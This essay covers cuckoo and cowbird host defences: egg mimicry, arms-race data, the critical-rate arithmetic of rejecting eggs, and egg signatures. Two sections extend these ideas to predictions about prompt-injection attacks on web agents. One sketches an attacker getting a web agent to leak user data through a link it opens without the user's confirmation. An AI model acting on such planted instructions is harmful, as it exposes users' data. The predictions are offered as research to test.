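Egg colour is better evidence of evolution than behaviour, because it is largely inherited. In southern Zambia, the cuckoo finch lays in the nests of the tawny-flanked prinia, a small warbler. Prinia eggs range from white and blue to brick red and olive green, but each female always lays the same type. Cuckoo finch eggs vary over a similar range. Cuckoo finches do not choose nests where their eggs match, so prinias reject many of them.

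Spottiswoode and Stevens (2012), in *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance*, compared prinia and cuckoo finch eggs from 2007 to 2009 with eggs a collector gathered in the same area, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. They measured the light each shell reflected and used a model of bird vision to calculate how different the eggs would look to a bird. In both species, recent eggs were more varied in colour. Even with samples of equal size, they filled almost four times as much of the space of colours birds can see. Olive eggs had become much more common among prinias, and the most common colour among cuckoo finch eggs had changed from red to blue.

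If the parasite is following the host, its eggs should best match host eggs from the same period. Older prinia eggs did match older cuckoo finch eggs clearly better than recent ones. Recent prinia eggs also matched recent cuckoo finch eggs better than older ones, but the difference was small and became unreliable when the researchers evened out the sample sizes. Host and parasite eggs matched more closely in the older sample, so the parasite may be the one lagging, with prinias diversifying faster than cuckoo finches can follow.

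The evidence is correlational, and there was no population free of cuckoo finches for comparison. Eggs can fade in a collection, but fading would not turn a mostly red set of eggs into a mostly blue one. Spottiswoode and Stevens suspect that egg colours change in cycles. As cuckoo finches follow prinias towards extreme colours, few parasitic eggs of average colour remain, so prinias that lay eggs of average colour regain an advantage.

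Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, examined the markings on 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs from 1970 to 2020. Prinia eggs have more complex patterns, and prinias use the difference to reject foreign eggs. Complexity increased over time across the two species combined, and the researchers detected no difference in rate between them. A statistical classifier that used only complexity assigned 72% of the older eggs and 70% of the recent ones to the right species, so mimicry had not measurably improved. Over those 50 years, the parasite evolved towards its host while the host evolved away. The rate of deception can therefore stay steady even while both species change rapidly.

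### Deception before and after the egg

Egg mimicry is one way brood parasites get past a host. Some also deceive it before they lay. *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports playback experiments in which the calls of female cuckoos made oriental reed warblers leave their nests more often than the calls of male cuckoos or doves did. The female's call may imitate that of a sparrowhawk, which preys on the warblers. Female cuckoo finches instead look harmless. *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird* (Feeney, Troscianko and colleagues, 2015) shows that their plumage is closer to that of common, harmless weaver birds than to that of their nearest relatives.

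Reed warblers reject many odd eggs but feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own chicks. One explanation, which biologists call strategy blocking, is that a good defence at one stage weakens selection for defences at later stages. A host that removes most cuckoo eggs rarely meets a cuckoo chick.

Arnon Lotem proposed another explanation, based on how hosts learn. Birds learn what their own eggs look like from the first clutch they lay. If they learned to recognise their chicks in the same way, a pair that raised a cuckoo in its first brood would have seen only the cuckoo and would reject its own young in every later brood, so it is safer to accept any chick in the nest. Both explanations may be true of the same host.

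A cuckoo chick that has been accepted still has to get enough food. Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble put single blackbird or song thrush chicks, each as heavy as a young cuckoo, into reed warbler nests. The warblers fed them less than they would feed a cuckoo, so size alone was not enough. When the researchers played a cuckoo chick's begging calls from a loudspeaker by the nest, the warblers fed the blackbird or thrush as much as they would feed a cuckoo. A recording of a whole brood of reed warbler chicks had the same effect.

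Warbler parents decide how much food to bring from the number of open mouths they see and the calls they hear. A single cuckoo chick has only one mouth to show, but it calls so fast that it sounds like several warbler chicks, and these calls seem to make up the difference. Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo chicks imitate extra mouths by displaying a patch of skin on each wing that is the colour of the inside of the mouth, and the hosts bring more food.

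The effect of supernormal begging calls depends on the host. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) reports that in a species that cuckoos seldom use, such calls reduced parental care. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks can adjust their calls, which normally resemble those of fairy-wrens, their usual host. According to *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*, when researchers moved newly hatched chicks to the nests of another species, the chicks' calls came to resemble those of the new host's young.

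Some hosts check their chicks. Superb fairy-wrens accept cuckoo eggs but often abandon a chick that is alone in the nest, as a cuckoo chick always is after pushing the others out. Some Australasian warblers called gerygones throw cuckoo chicks out within hours of hatching. Some cuckoos that face such hosts have evolved chicks that look like the host's. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* (2026) notes that most research has dealt with eggs, so later defences may be more common than they appear.

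### Predictions about trained agents and their attackers

The arms race is a theory about evolving species. Its extension to web agents is an inference, and it leads to three predictions.

If this view is right, agents should fail less often on forms of attack that their developers have trained them against than on unfamiliar forms. Researchers can test this by training a copy of a model against one kind of prompt injection, then trying both versions on that kind and on a new one. Comparing two separate agents would not be a fair test, because one may be more capable. Researchers could also repeat the comparison that Spottiswoode and Stevens made with eggs, which is easier with software because old versions still run. Each version of an agent should resist attacks that existed when it was trained better than those that came later. The prediction would be wrong if training against one form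 of attack protected an agent equally well against all others.

This view predicts that once a defence works, attackers will change the form of the attack, its stage or its target. They might disguise the wording of an instruction, as a cuckoo's egg mimics its host's. They might wait until the agent has accepted a page and plant the instruction in a file it then downloads, much as a cuckoo chick deceives parents that check only eggs. Or they might attack a less protected agent. Attackers can plan, so they may switch within days, and only records of attacks over time can show whether they do. A defence that made attacks rarer everywhere, with no rise in other forms, stages or targets, would count against the prediction.

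Successful attacks should also avoid whatever triggers a check. Suppose an agent asks its user to confirm every payment but opens links without asking. An attacker who wants the user's data could have the agent put it in the address of a link and open the link without the user's confirmation. A working check stops the attacks that trigger it, so successful attacks would rarely trigger checks even if attackers had not adapted. Researchers should therefore compare all attempts, including failures, before and after developers add a check. If attackers adapt as cuckoos have, a growing share of attempts should avoid the trigger.

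## The view that some deception is accepted because rejecting it costs more

Great reed warblers on the banks of the Chikuma river in Japan rejected 61.5% of cuckoo eggs and kept the rest. Yet 94% of the birds could reject an egg that looked very different from their own, whereas many should have been unable to reject eggs at all if their defences merely lagged behind the cuckoo's. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995), in *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution*, conclude that the warblers kept some cuckoo eggs because a stricter rule would have made them throw out too many of their own.

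Biologists call this the equilibrium hypothesis. On this view, a deceived host may be as well adapted as it can be, and the deception can last indefinitely because the host would lose more by preventing it than by accepting it.

### When rejecting an egg pays

In 1996, Nicholas Davies, Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik calculated when a reed warbler should try to reject an egg that closely resembles its own. They counted how many of the warbler's own eggs survive. Davies sets out the steps:

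1. A pair that accepts every egg keeps all 4 of its eggs if no cuckoo has visited.
2. If a cuckoo has visited, an accepting pair ends up with 0, because the cuckoo chick pushes everything else out.
3. A rejecting pair with a cuckoo's egg starts with 3 of its own, because the cuckoo took one. In 30% of cases it throws out the wrong egg and loses the whole brood to the cuckoo chick. In the other 70% it removes the cuckoo's egg but cracks an average of 0.5 of its own, which leaves 2.5. The average is 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.75.
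4. A rejecting pair without a cuckoo's egg is assumed to make mistakes in the same 30% of cases and loses 1.2 eggs each time. The average is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 3.64, which Davies rounds to 3.6.

| | Unparasitised nest | Parasitised nest |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 4 | 0 |
| Reject | 3.6 | 1.75 |

Let *c* be what a pair loses by rejecting in an unparasitised nest, here 0.4 eggs, and *b* what it gains by rejecting in a parasitised one, here 1.75. If the parasitism rate is *p*, rejecting pays when *bp* is greater than *c*(1 − *p*). The two are equal at the critical rate:

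*p*\* = *c* / (*c* + *b*) = 0.4 / 2.15 ≈ 19%

Without the rounding of 3.64, the result is 17%. The 1996 paper gives a range of 19% to 41%.

At a parasitism rate of 30%, accepters keep an average of 2.8 eggs and rejecters about 3.0. At 10%, accepters keep 3.6 and rejecters about 3.4. Cuckoos parasitised 22% of nests at Davies's fenland sites in 1985 but only 9% the next year, and the British average is lower still. The warblers mostly behaved as the calculation suggests they should, accepting 97% of mimetic model eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs.

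The same arithmetic can also favour a very jumpy animal. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, considers someone who hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and gives complete protection, while staying when there is a lion means a loss of 10,000. Fleeing is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 escapes are false alarms. People similarly put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they make toast.

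Nesse's rule is a case of the critical rate. Fleeing when there is no lion uses 100 calories, so *c* is 100, and fleeing from a real lion saves 10,000 − 100 calories, so *b* is 9,900. A person should flee at a small chance of danger because fleeing uses few calories compared with what it can save. Rejecting loses the warbler more in proportion to what it saves, so the warbler should ignore a larger chance of parasitism.

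### Learning which eggs are one's own

A host makes a recognition error when it mistakes its own egg for a foreign one. Lotem and colleagues think such errors are likely because the eggs in one clutch can differ in shade, and a bird has to learn how much its own eggs vary.

Two experiments tested whether learning affects how birds respond to foreign eggs. In the first, researchers replaced each egg with one painted dark brown soon after the female laid it, so that she saw little of her own eggs. In the second, they let females incubate a normal clutch, removed it, and put an egg painted light brown in each female's next nest. In both, earlier exposure to their own eggs affected how the birds responded to the painted ones.

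Acceptance was more common in the middle of the season, when more of the breeding females were young. Younger females also laid more variable clutches, so an odd egg in a young female's nest was more likely to be her own. It therefore makes sense for her to tolerate odd eggs while she learns, even though she will sometimes accept a cuckoo's.

Learning carries another risk. If a cuckoo parasitises a female's first clutch, she may learn the cuckoo's egg as one of her own and accept similar eggs for the rest of her life. Biologists call this misimprinting. A population that learns this way may never reach 100% rejection, however long it lives with cuckoos.

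*Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* (Moskát, Bán and Hauber, 2014) compared great reed warblers of different ages in Hungary. The researchers put a foreign egg in each nest before the female began to lay and another after she had laid five. Seven of eight first-time breeders accepted both. The 11 older birds rejected more, especially the later egg. This fits the learning account, but the researchers did not follow young birds into later seasons to see whether they had learned the wrong egg. Older birds have also had more chances to see cuckoos, and several other studies of cuckoo hosts found no effect of age.

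Lotem also used misimprinting to explain why reed warblers accept any chick. Hosts run less risk of learning to recognise the wrong chick where the parasite grows up beside their own chicks, because even a parent parasitised in its first brood sees its own young too. Learning can then benefit the host, and selection should favour parasite chicks that resemble the host's. *Vidua* finch chicks grow up in mixed broods and match the mouth patterns and colours of their nestmates. When Davies wrote his review, researchers had not yet tested whether the finches' hosts learn in this way.

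### How hosts adjust to the risk

If the best response depends on the parasitism rate, a host should benefit from rejecting eggs more readily when cuckoos are nearby. Davies reports that reed warblers rejected 56% of mimetic eggs after seeing a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. Cuckoos sometimes visit a nest without laying, so seeing one isn't certain proof of parasitism, which may be why the warblers didn't reject every time.

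The longest record of such adjustment comes from Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) reports that parasitism there fell from more than a fifth of reed warbler nests in 1985 to 1% in 2012. Its count for mimetic eggs in the early years is lower than Davies's, but it also shows that seeing a cuckoo had a clear effect.

| Model eggs rejected at Wicken Fen | 1985–86 | 1997 | 2012 |
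|---|---|---|---|
| Non-mimetic | 31 of 42 (74%) | 32 of 126 (25%) | 11 of 59 (19%) |
| Mimetic, no cuckoo shown | 1 of 25 (4%) | 6 of 39 (15%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Mimetic, after a cuckoo was shown | 9 of 23 (39%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

As cuckoos declined, the warblers stopped rejecting most non-mimetic eggs, and seeing a cuckoo no longer made them more likely to reject mimetic ones. They also mobbed cuckoos less, but mobbed jays and sparrowhawks about as often as before, so they had not simply become less aggressive overall.

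Rejection probably fell too fast between 1985 and 1997 for evolution to explain the change, according to calculations with a genetic model. Across the years of the experiments, individual warblers were also more likely to reject an egg if more nests around the fen were being parasitised while they were laying. Within 1985 and 1986 alone, the relationship was similar but not statistically significant, so some of the overall relationship may reflect other differences between years.

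In *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, Lindholm (1999) also found that warblers across four British sites accepted more model eggs where the parasitism rate was lower. Young reed warblers settle an average of nearly 50 km from where they hatched, so genetic differences between the sites are unlikely to last.

Flexibility is useful to reed warblers because the risk of cuckoo parasitism varies unpredictably. They live in scattered reedbeds, each with room for only a few cuckoos. Lindholm simulated cuckoo populations founded by a single female, and half died out within five years. A warbler with a fixed level of strictness would often be too strict or too lenient.

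Hosts need reliable cues to adjust their egg rejection well, and seeing a cuckoo once may not be enough. Lindholm showed warblers a stuffed cuckoo at two sites with little or no parasitism, but this did not make them reject more eggs. At one of the sites, presenting stuffed cuckoos and recorded calls for several hours a day had no effect either.

Neighbours' behaviour may help to explain this. In 2013 and 2014, when cuckoos parasitised about 5% of nests at Wicken Fen, researchers put a model cuckoo at a pair's own nest, on a neighbour's territory, or both. They played recorded mobbing calls on the neighbour's territory to attract the pair. Rejection rose only when the pair had encountered a cuckoo in both places. Showing a pair two cuckoos at its own nest had less effect, so the number of sightings could not explain the result.

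Finding one foreign egg can also make hosts more likely to reject the next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, tested grey bushchats, which lay blue eggs, in south-western China. The birds rejected only 1 of 18 blue model eggs. In another group, the researchers first added a white egg, which the bushchats removed, and then a blue model, which they rejected in 6 of 11 cases.

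One obvious foreign egg may have made the bushchats stricter about a less obvious one. But the second group received the blue model later in incubation, so the birds had more time to learn their own eggs. Too few bushchats accepted the white egg for the researchers to test whether merely seeing it had the same effect.

### Recognising an egg and keeping it

A host that keeps a foreign egg may still have recognised it. Lindholm watched reed warblers peck at hard model eggs, up to 100 times in half an hour. At Wicken Fen, the birds that pecked went on to reject the egg, but at the two sites with little or no parasitism, they were as likely to keep it as to reject it.

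At one of these sites, Lindholm also painted some of the warblers' own eggs brown, which made them look odd but left them easy to break. The birds rejected the painted eggs more often than the hard models. They could evidently tell that an egg was odd, but put less effort into removing it where there were no cuckoos.

In *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a model cuckoo egg to each of 96 Daurian redstart nests in north-eastern China and filmed the birds. They counted a female as recognising the egg if she pecked at it, because females never pecked at their own eggs. Females that inspected the clutch more often or for longer were more likely to recognise the egg, but no more likely to remove it.

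Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work on the same species that links the decision to remove a foreign egg to the risk of parasitism. When the risk was high, every female that recognised the foreign egg removed it, but when there was no risk, half of those that recognised it kept it. In the 2026 experiment, however, some females kept an egg they had recognised even though all faced a similar risk, so other differences between individuals must matter too.

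### A stable mixture of accepters and rejecters

The reed warbler calculation treats the parasitism rate as fixed, but hosts that reject more eggs leave fewer cuckoos to parasitise nests in later years. Takasu (1999) models hosts and cuckoos together in *The role of theoretical models explaining the relationships between brood parasites*.

In the basic model, one parasite uses one host species, and each host inherits a tendency to accept or reject. Rejecters do better than accepters only when the density of parasites is above a critical level. Starting from a population of accepters, the model runs as follows:

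1. Parasites can breed in every nest they use, and in all but very small host populations their density rises above the critical level.
2. A few rejecters appear. They leave more offspring than accepters, so rejection spreads.
3. Parasites can breed only in the remaining accepters' nests, so their numbers fall and rejection becomes less useful.
4. When parasite density reaches the critical level, accepters and rejecters do equally well, and neither type spreads further.

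The mixture of accepters and rejecters is stable because, if rejecters become too common, parasites fall below the critical level, accepters leave more offspring, and the parasites recover. A larger host population ends up with a larger share of rejecters, but never 100%, because the parasite would die out first. The fewer offspring hosts lose by rejecting, the lower the density of parasites at equilibrium. If hosts lost none, the model's parasite would always die out.

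Takasu also models a parasite that uses several host species, as the brown-headed cowbird does, each with its own critical level. At equilibrium, the hosts with the lowest critical levels all reject, those with the highest all accept, and at most one species includes both accepters and rejecters. This could explain why cowbird host species tend to be either accepters or rejecters, while more cuckoo host species have a mix of both. The lag view attributes the same pattern to how quickly rejection spreads.

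The two explanations can be tested against each other. If acceptance is an equilibrium, hosts that lose little by rejecting eggs should be the ones that reject them. If acceptance reflects a lag, because a useful mutation has not yet arisen, there should be no such relationship. Species that reject cowbird eggs tend to be larger, and larger birds may find rejection easier, which favours equilibrium. But Takasu acknowledges that nobody had measured the losses from rejection well enough to decide, and that lag may explain acceptance by some hosts that cowbirds reached only recently.

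Takasu argues that most cuckoo hosts are probably near equilibrium. In the model, rejection spreads in less than several hundred years, compared with several thousand in an earlier calculation that held the parasitism rate constant. The model leaves out migration between populations, which could keep bringing accepters into heavily parasitised areas. Takasu expects the mixture of acceptance and rejection to persist if individuals adjust their behaviour instead of inheriting it and reject only when doing so benefits them.

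### Other costs, including punishment

Birds may accept a parasitic egg even when they recognize it. Many small-billed birds struggle to remove a cowbird's thick-shelled egg, so they must either accept it or desert the nest. If nest sites are scarce or the season is nearly over, deserting may reduce a host's breeding success more than raising the cowbird would, especially if some of the host's own chicks survive.

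In Australia, a long breeding season can reduce the harm that parasitism does to hosts. Splendid fairy-wrens that raise a cuckoo first still have time for a brood of their own. Pairs that raise their own chicks first are less likely to breed again that year, because the young stay on the territory and it has limited room. Over a whole season, parasitised pairs can therefore raise as many young as other pairs. Davies points out that this does not explain why they do not reject the egg and avoid the work of raising the cuckoo.

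A parasite may also make rejection harmful to the host. In 1979, Amotz Zahavi suggested that cuckoos might punish hosts that reject their eggs by destroying the rest of the brood, as the Mafia punishes people who refuse to pay. Suppose a host raises one chick of its own alongside the parasite if it accepts the egg, or three if it rejects the egg and escapes punishment. If it cannot nest again, it raises more of its own chicks on average by accepting when parasites destroy more than two-thirds of rejecters' broods.

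Punishing hosts for rejecting eggs is unlikely to work for cuckoos whose chicks kill all the host's young, because those hosts gain nothing by accepting and would do better to start again elsewhere. But great spotted cuckoo chicks often grow up alongside magpie chicks, and Davies cites experimental evidence from Spain that magpies gain by accepting the eggs to avoid punishment. Jeffrey Hoover and Scott Robinson reported in 2007 that a cowbird species also retaliates in a way that favours acceptance.

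### How often hosts throw out their own eggs

The case for equilibrium in cuckoo hosts rests largely on recognition errors, and some field studies have found few or none. Stokke, Røskaft and colleagues, in *Disappearance of eggs from non-parasitized nests of brood parasite hosts*, checked unparasitised nests daily in eight populations of seven species. They counted every egg that vanished as a recognition error, which overstates the number of errors because predators also take eggs and parents knock them out by accident.

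Even so, eggs vanished from only about 7% of reed warbler and great reed warbler nests, and from less than 1% of the other species' nests. For those other species, the critical parasitism rate was at most 1.2%. In seven of the eight populations, the actual rate was at least as high as the critical rate, so rejection should benefit the hosts.

Reed warblers in Spain were the exception. Cuckoos parasitised 2% of their nests, while the critical rate was between 2.9% and 23.3%, depending on what share of the birds the researchers counted as rejecters. Stokke and colleagues conclude that recognition errors matter little for most hosts but may matter for species like this one, which has variable clutches, cuckoo eggs that resemble its own and a changing risk of parasitism.

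When parasitism is rare, even occasional errors can outweigh the benefit of rejecting cuckoo eggs. Lindholm calculated that at a parasitism rate of 1%, a reed warbler does better to accept cuckoo eggs if rejecting them would lead it to throw out one of its own eggs in more than about 0.5% of unparasitised nests. Moskát and colleagues found no such errors in 27 unparasitised nests, but a study would need hundreds of nests to detect a rate that low.

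The estimates also differ because they rest on different assumptions about how often rejection succeeds. Stokke and colleagues assume that a rejecter removes every cuckoo egg, while Lindholm uses 19% for mimetic eggs. Suppose a host with four eggs loses an average of 0.05 of them to mistakes. If it removes every cuckoo egg, the critical rate is about 1.7%. If it removes only 19%, the critical rate rises to about 8%, because rejection saves far fewer broods. Mistakes therefore better explain why hosts accept mimetic eggs than why they accept eggs that look nothing like their own.

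The dispute over reed warblers will remain until researchers film how the eggs disappear. At one site, cuckoos took eggs from 12% of nests without laying in them, and an observer could easily mistake such a loss for a host's error. But much of the evidence for flexible defences does not depend on how often hosts make errors. Reed warblers became less strict about rejecting eggs as cuckoos declined, which suggests that rejecting eggs harms the hosts in some way.

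Davies concludes that some hosts are probably at equilibrium while others are still evolving defences. Stokke and colleagues consider evolutionary lag the most plausible explanation for most hosts that accept cowbird eggs, but allow that errors may limit rejection in reed warblers.

### Predictions about how strict an agent should be

The equilibrium view concerns animals shaped by selection. If it extends to web agents, which is an inference, it leads to three predictions.

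The defence that serves users best should still let some deception through. If refusing a harmless instruction costs a user $1 in lost time and refusing a hostile one saves $99, refusing is worthwhile only when the chance that the instruction is hostile exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The agent should therefore follow an instruction that has a 0.5% chance of being hostile, although one in 200 such instructions will harm the user. Researchers could test this prediction by varying how strict an agent is and measuring the average outcome for users on a realistic mix of pages. The prediction would be wrong if the best setting blocked every attack, as it could if the agent always told hostile instructions from harmless ones.

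A well-adjusted agent should also be more suspicious on sites where attacks are common, and more careful about sending money than about opening a page. Researchers could test this by placing the same doubtful instruction in tasks with different stakes, or by showing the agent an obvious attack first, as Li and colleagues did with the white egg. They should also show some agents a harmless but equally strange passage, to check whether anything unusual makes an agent cautious. An agent that was equally strict every time would count against the prediction. Agents lack the evolved flexibility of reed warblers, so they may adjust only if their training or their developers' rules make them do so.

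Finally, defences that often disrupt an agent's ordinary work should weaken when attacks become rare. A developer who receives many complaints about refused pages and few reports of attacks has a reason to loosen the agent's checks. Defences that rarely disrupt the agent's work should last longer, just as chaffinches go on rejecting foreign eggs where cuckoos rarely parasitise them. Researchers could test this by running successive versions of an agent on the same set of old attacks and comparing the results with records of how common those attacks were. If disruptive checks stayed just as strict long after the attacks had stopped, the prediction would be wrong.

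## The view that better marks of identity can reduce both kinds of error

Hosts that reject more foreign eggs usually lose more of their own, but they can evolve eggs that are easier to recognise. The eggs of the fork-tailed drongo, an African songbird, range from white to reddish-brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched. Each female lays one type all her life. Biologists call this type an egg signature because it differs between females and helps each recognise her own eggs.

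African cuckoos lay in drongo nests, and their eggs vary over the same range as drongo eggs. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) measured the eggs of both species in southern Zambia. A statistical classifier assigned only about two-thirds of the eggs to the right species, while guessing would get half right.

The researchers also replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo nests with another drongo's egg, choosing a similar-looking one where they could. The drongos rejected 76 of these eggs, and in six nests they removed one of their own. From these results, Lund and colleagues calculated that drongos would reject 93.7% of real cuckoo eggs. If every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg, the rejection rate would be 35.9%. The sample included just 28 cuckoo eggs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between them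 is large.

A drongo does much better by comparing each egg with the type she lays than by following a general rule about what cuckoo eggs look like. The two populations of eggs are so similar that a general rule would hardly help, but any one cuckoo's egg matches only a few drongos' eggs.

Oriental reed warblers seem unable to make this comparison. Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, gave 30 pairs an egg from another reed warbler pair, and all 30 accepted it. Other pairs rejected 35 of 37 plain budgerigar eggs. The warblers may know what their species' eggs look like without knowing their own, or they may accept a close match because they are unsure. Either way, they would accept a cuckoo egg that was a perfect copy.

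### Why distinctive eggs tend to be less consistent

A good signature is distinctive, meaning that it differs from other females' signatures, so a parasite's egg is less likely to match it. It is also consistent, meaning that all the eggs in a clutch look alike, so a foreign egg stands out and the host's own eggs are less likely to look foreign. Charles Swynnerton, who studied egg rejection in south-eastern Africa, proposed the benefit of distinctiveness in 1918.

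Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, measured 1,942 eggs from 25 species of African warblers and weavers. Species whose egg colours and markings varied more between females had less consistent clutches. This was true of parasitised and unparasitised species alike, although one might expect parasitised species to have both distinctive eggs and consistent clutches.

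A female's eggs can also be distinctive because they combine ordinary features unpredictably. If spot size doesn't predict background colour, a parasite has to match both. Parasitised species had less predictable combinations than unparasitised ones. Among parasitised species, those with the least predictable combinations also had the least consistent clutches. Unparasitised species showed no such relationship, although the difference between the two groups was no longer significant in some of the checks.

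Strategy blocking could explain this pattern. A host that rarely meets a matching egg gains little from making its own clutch more uniform, and may also gain little from discriminating more finely. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2011) compares three African warblers and finds that the species with the most variable eggs was the least precise at telling foreign eggs from its own.

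Distinctiveness and consistency also conflict in species without parasites. Strategy blocking cannot explain this, but the way birds make eggs may. Dixit, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Repeatable randomness, invariant properties, and the design of biological signatures of identity*, found the same conflict within one species, the tawny-flanked prinia. Across 125 clutches, females whose eggs had more unusual markings tended to lay less uniform eggs (correlation −0.39). The paper suggests that a random process in the shell gland makes each female's eggs differ from other females' eggs, but also makes it hard for her to repeat her pattern.

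Some egg features may help birds reduce both kinds of error. The size of individual markings varied less within prinia clutches than between them, while their position and angle varied as much within clutches as between them. Size should therefore be a good way for prinias to tell their own eggs from foreign ones. But in 119 experiments, differences in this fine measure of size did not predict which eggs prinias rejected. The differences may be too small for the birds to use, or selection may be too weak because many prinias never meet a cuckoo finch.

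### Eggs that fall into categories

Most egg features vary continuously, as human height does, but in the zitting cisticola they fall into distinct categories. The background is blue or white, and the markings are small speckles or large blotches, either pale or dark. That would allow eight combinations, but no females lay eggs with dark blotches, so only six occur.

In their 2026 paper, Dixit and colleagues tested whether these categories help the cisticola avoid errors. They worked in southern Zambia with four host species of the cuckoo finch. In each nest, they replaced one egg with one from another female of the same species and checked for four days whether the host rejected it. They then identified which differences between the foreign egg and the host's clutch best predicted rejection.

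| Host | Nests | Features that best predicted rejection | Variation between females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zitting cisticola | 90 | Background colour, size and darkness of markings | Two categories for each feature |
| Croaking cisticola | 50 | Background colour, area covered by markings, darkness of markings | Two categories for colour, otherwise continuous |
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 157 | Background colour, area covered by markings, how the markings are spread | Continuous |
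| Red-faced cisticola | 58 | Darkness and number of markings | Continuous |

Zitting cisticolas rejected 51 of the 52 foreign eggs that differed from their own in at least one category and accepted 35 of the 38 that matched in every category. They almost always decided within a day, while the other hosts sometimes took several.

The cisticolas accepted 36 of 90 foreign eggs, or 40%, compared with about half for the other species, but their test was unusually hard. The researchers could use only the eggs available that day, and they needed eggs of a similar colour to study the effect of markings, so 42% of the foreign eggs matched the host's category. If the six categories were equally common and the eggs were chosen at random, only about 17% would match. Based on their responses to matching and non-matching eggs, the cisticolas would then accept about 17% of foreign eggs overall.

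Dixit and colleagues made a more detailed correction by using the experiments to model how each species responds to differences between eggs. They then applied the model to 1,000 random pairings of a host clutch with another female's egg. The estimated rate of false acceptance was 15.4% for zitting cisticolas and more than 35% for each of the other three species. When they used real cuckoo finch eggs instead, the estimates were 15.2% for zitting cisticolas and 34.7% for prinias.

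Zitting cisticolas also made the fewest false rejections, with one in 90 experiments. The evidence on false rejections is less clear, because the same modelling method predicted that they would reject 11% of their own eggs, only slightly less than it predicted for croaking cisticolas. The birds may recognise their eggs by features the researchers did not measure, or a foreign egg may draw attention away from an odd one of their own. The researchers did not test whether the differences in error rates between species were statistically significant.

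### How categories avoid the usual trade-off

To find out why categories might help, Dixit and colleagues simulated nests with three host eggs. Half the nests also had one parasitic egg. Eggs had a single feature, which varied either continuously or around two separate peaks. The overall variation between females was the same in both cases.

In one version, hosts rejected any egg that differed from their own type by more than a set limit. Few eggs lie in the gap between the two peaks, so a host can raise its limit without accepting many more foreign eggs, until the limit reaches the other peak. At intermediate limits, hosts with two peaks therefore accepted fewer foreign eggs than hosts with continuous variation, and rejected about as many of their own.

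In another version, hosts with categories used a simpler rule: accept every egg of their own category and reject all others. The error rates follow in four steps:

1. Suppose there are *n* equally common categories, and all the eggs in a clutch belong to one of them.
2. The host accepts every egg of that category, so it never rejects its own.
3. A parasite that lays in nests at random matches the host's category with probability 1/*n*. The host therefore makes a false acceptance in 1/*n* of parasitised nests.
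4. If a share *P* of nests is parasitised, a false acceptance occurs in *P*/*n* of all nests.

With two categories and half the nests parasitised, hosts wrongly accept the parasite's egg in 25% of all nests, or half of the parasitised ones. With six categories, they accept it in about 17% of parasitised nests, close to the 15% estimated for zitting cisticolas.

A host with continuous variation can match these rates only by being very strict. In the simulation, its eggs varied around its own type with a standard deviation of 0.25, and types varied between females by the same amount. The difference between a host's type and a random parasite's egg therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.354. If the host rejects any egg that differs from its type by more than *t*, and Φ(*x*) is again the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, then:

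- false acceptances per parasitic egg = 2Φ(*t*/0.354) − 1
- false rejections per own egg inspected = 2(1 − Φ(*t*/0.25))

Setting the first of these to 1/*n* gives the value of *t* at which the host does as well against parasites as a host with *n* categories. The second gives the share of its own eggs it would throw out at that value.

| Categories | Parasitic eggs accepted | Own eggs rejected, with categories | Own eggs rejected, with continuous variation |
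|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 34% |
| 3 | 33% | 0% | 54% |
| 6 | 17% | 0% | 77% |

These figures exaggerate the advantage for real birds. The simulated categories allow no variation within a clutch, while the continuous eggs vary as much within a clutch as types do between females. Drongo eggs, for example, vary less within a clutch than the simulated continuous eggs. Real hosts also compare several features at once.

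When eggs fall into sharply distinct categories, a host no longer has to trade one kind of error for the other, because it makes the same few errors wherever it sets its threshold in the empty gap between categories. The foreign eggs that still pass belong to the host's own category, so a stricter threshold would not exclude them. Having more categories would reduce these errors, since fewer foreign eggs would match the host's own.

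### What the result assumes

The 1/*n* result holds only if parasites do not choose nests where their eggs match. Cuckoo finches do not seem to choose, but other parasites may. If a share *q* of parasites chose matching nests and the rest laid at random, the rate of false acceptance would be *q* + (1 − *q*)/*n*. With six categories and half the parasites choosing, it would rise from 17% to 58%.

Researchers disagree about whether common cuckoos choose nests whose eggs match their own. In *Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy*, Zhang, Santema and colleagues (2023) studied cuckoos that parasitise Daurian redstarts, which lay either blue or pink eggs. They placed artificial clutches of each colour near active nests and concluded that the cuckoos preferred the blue ones.

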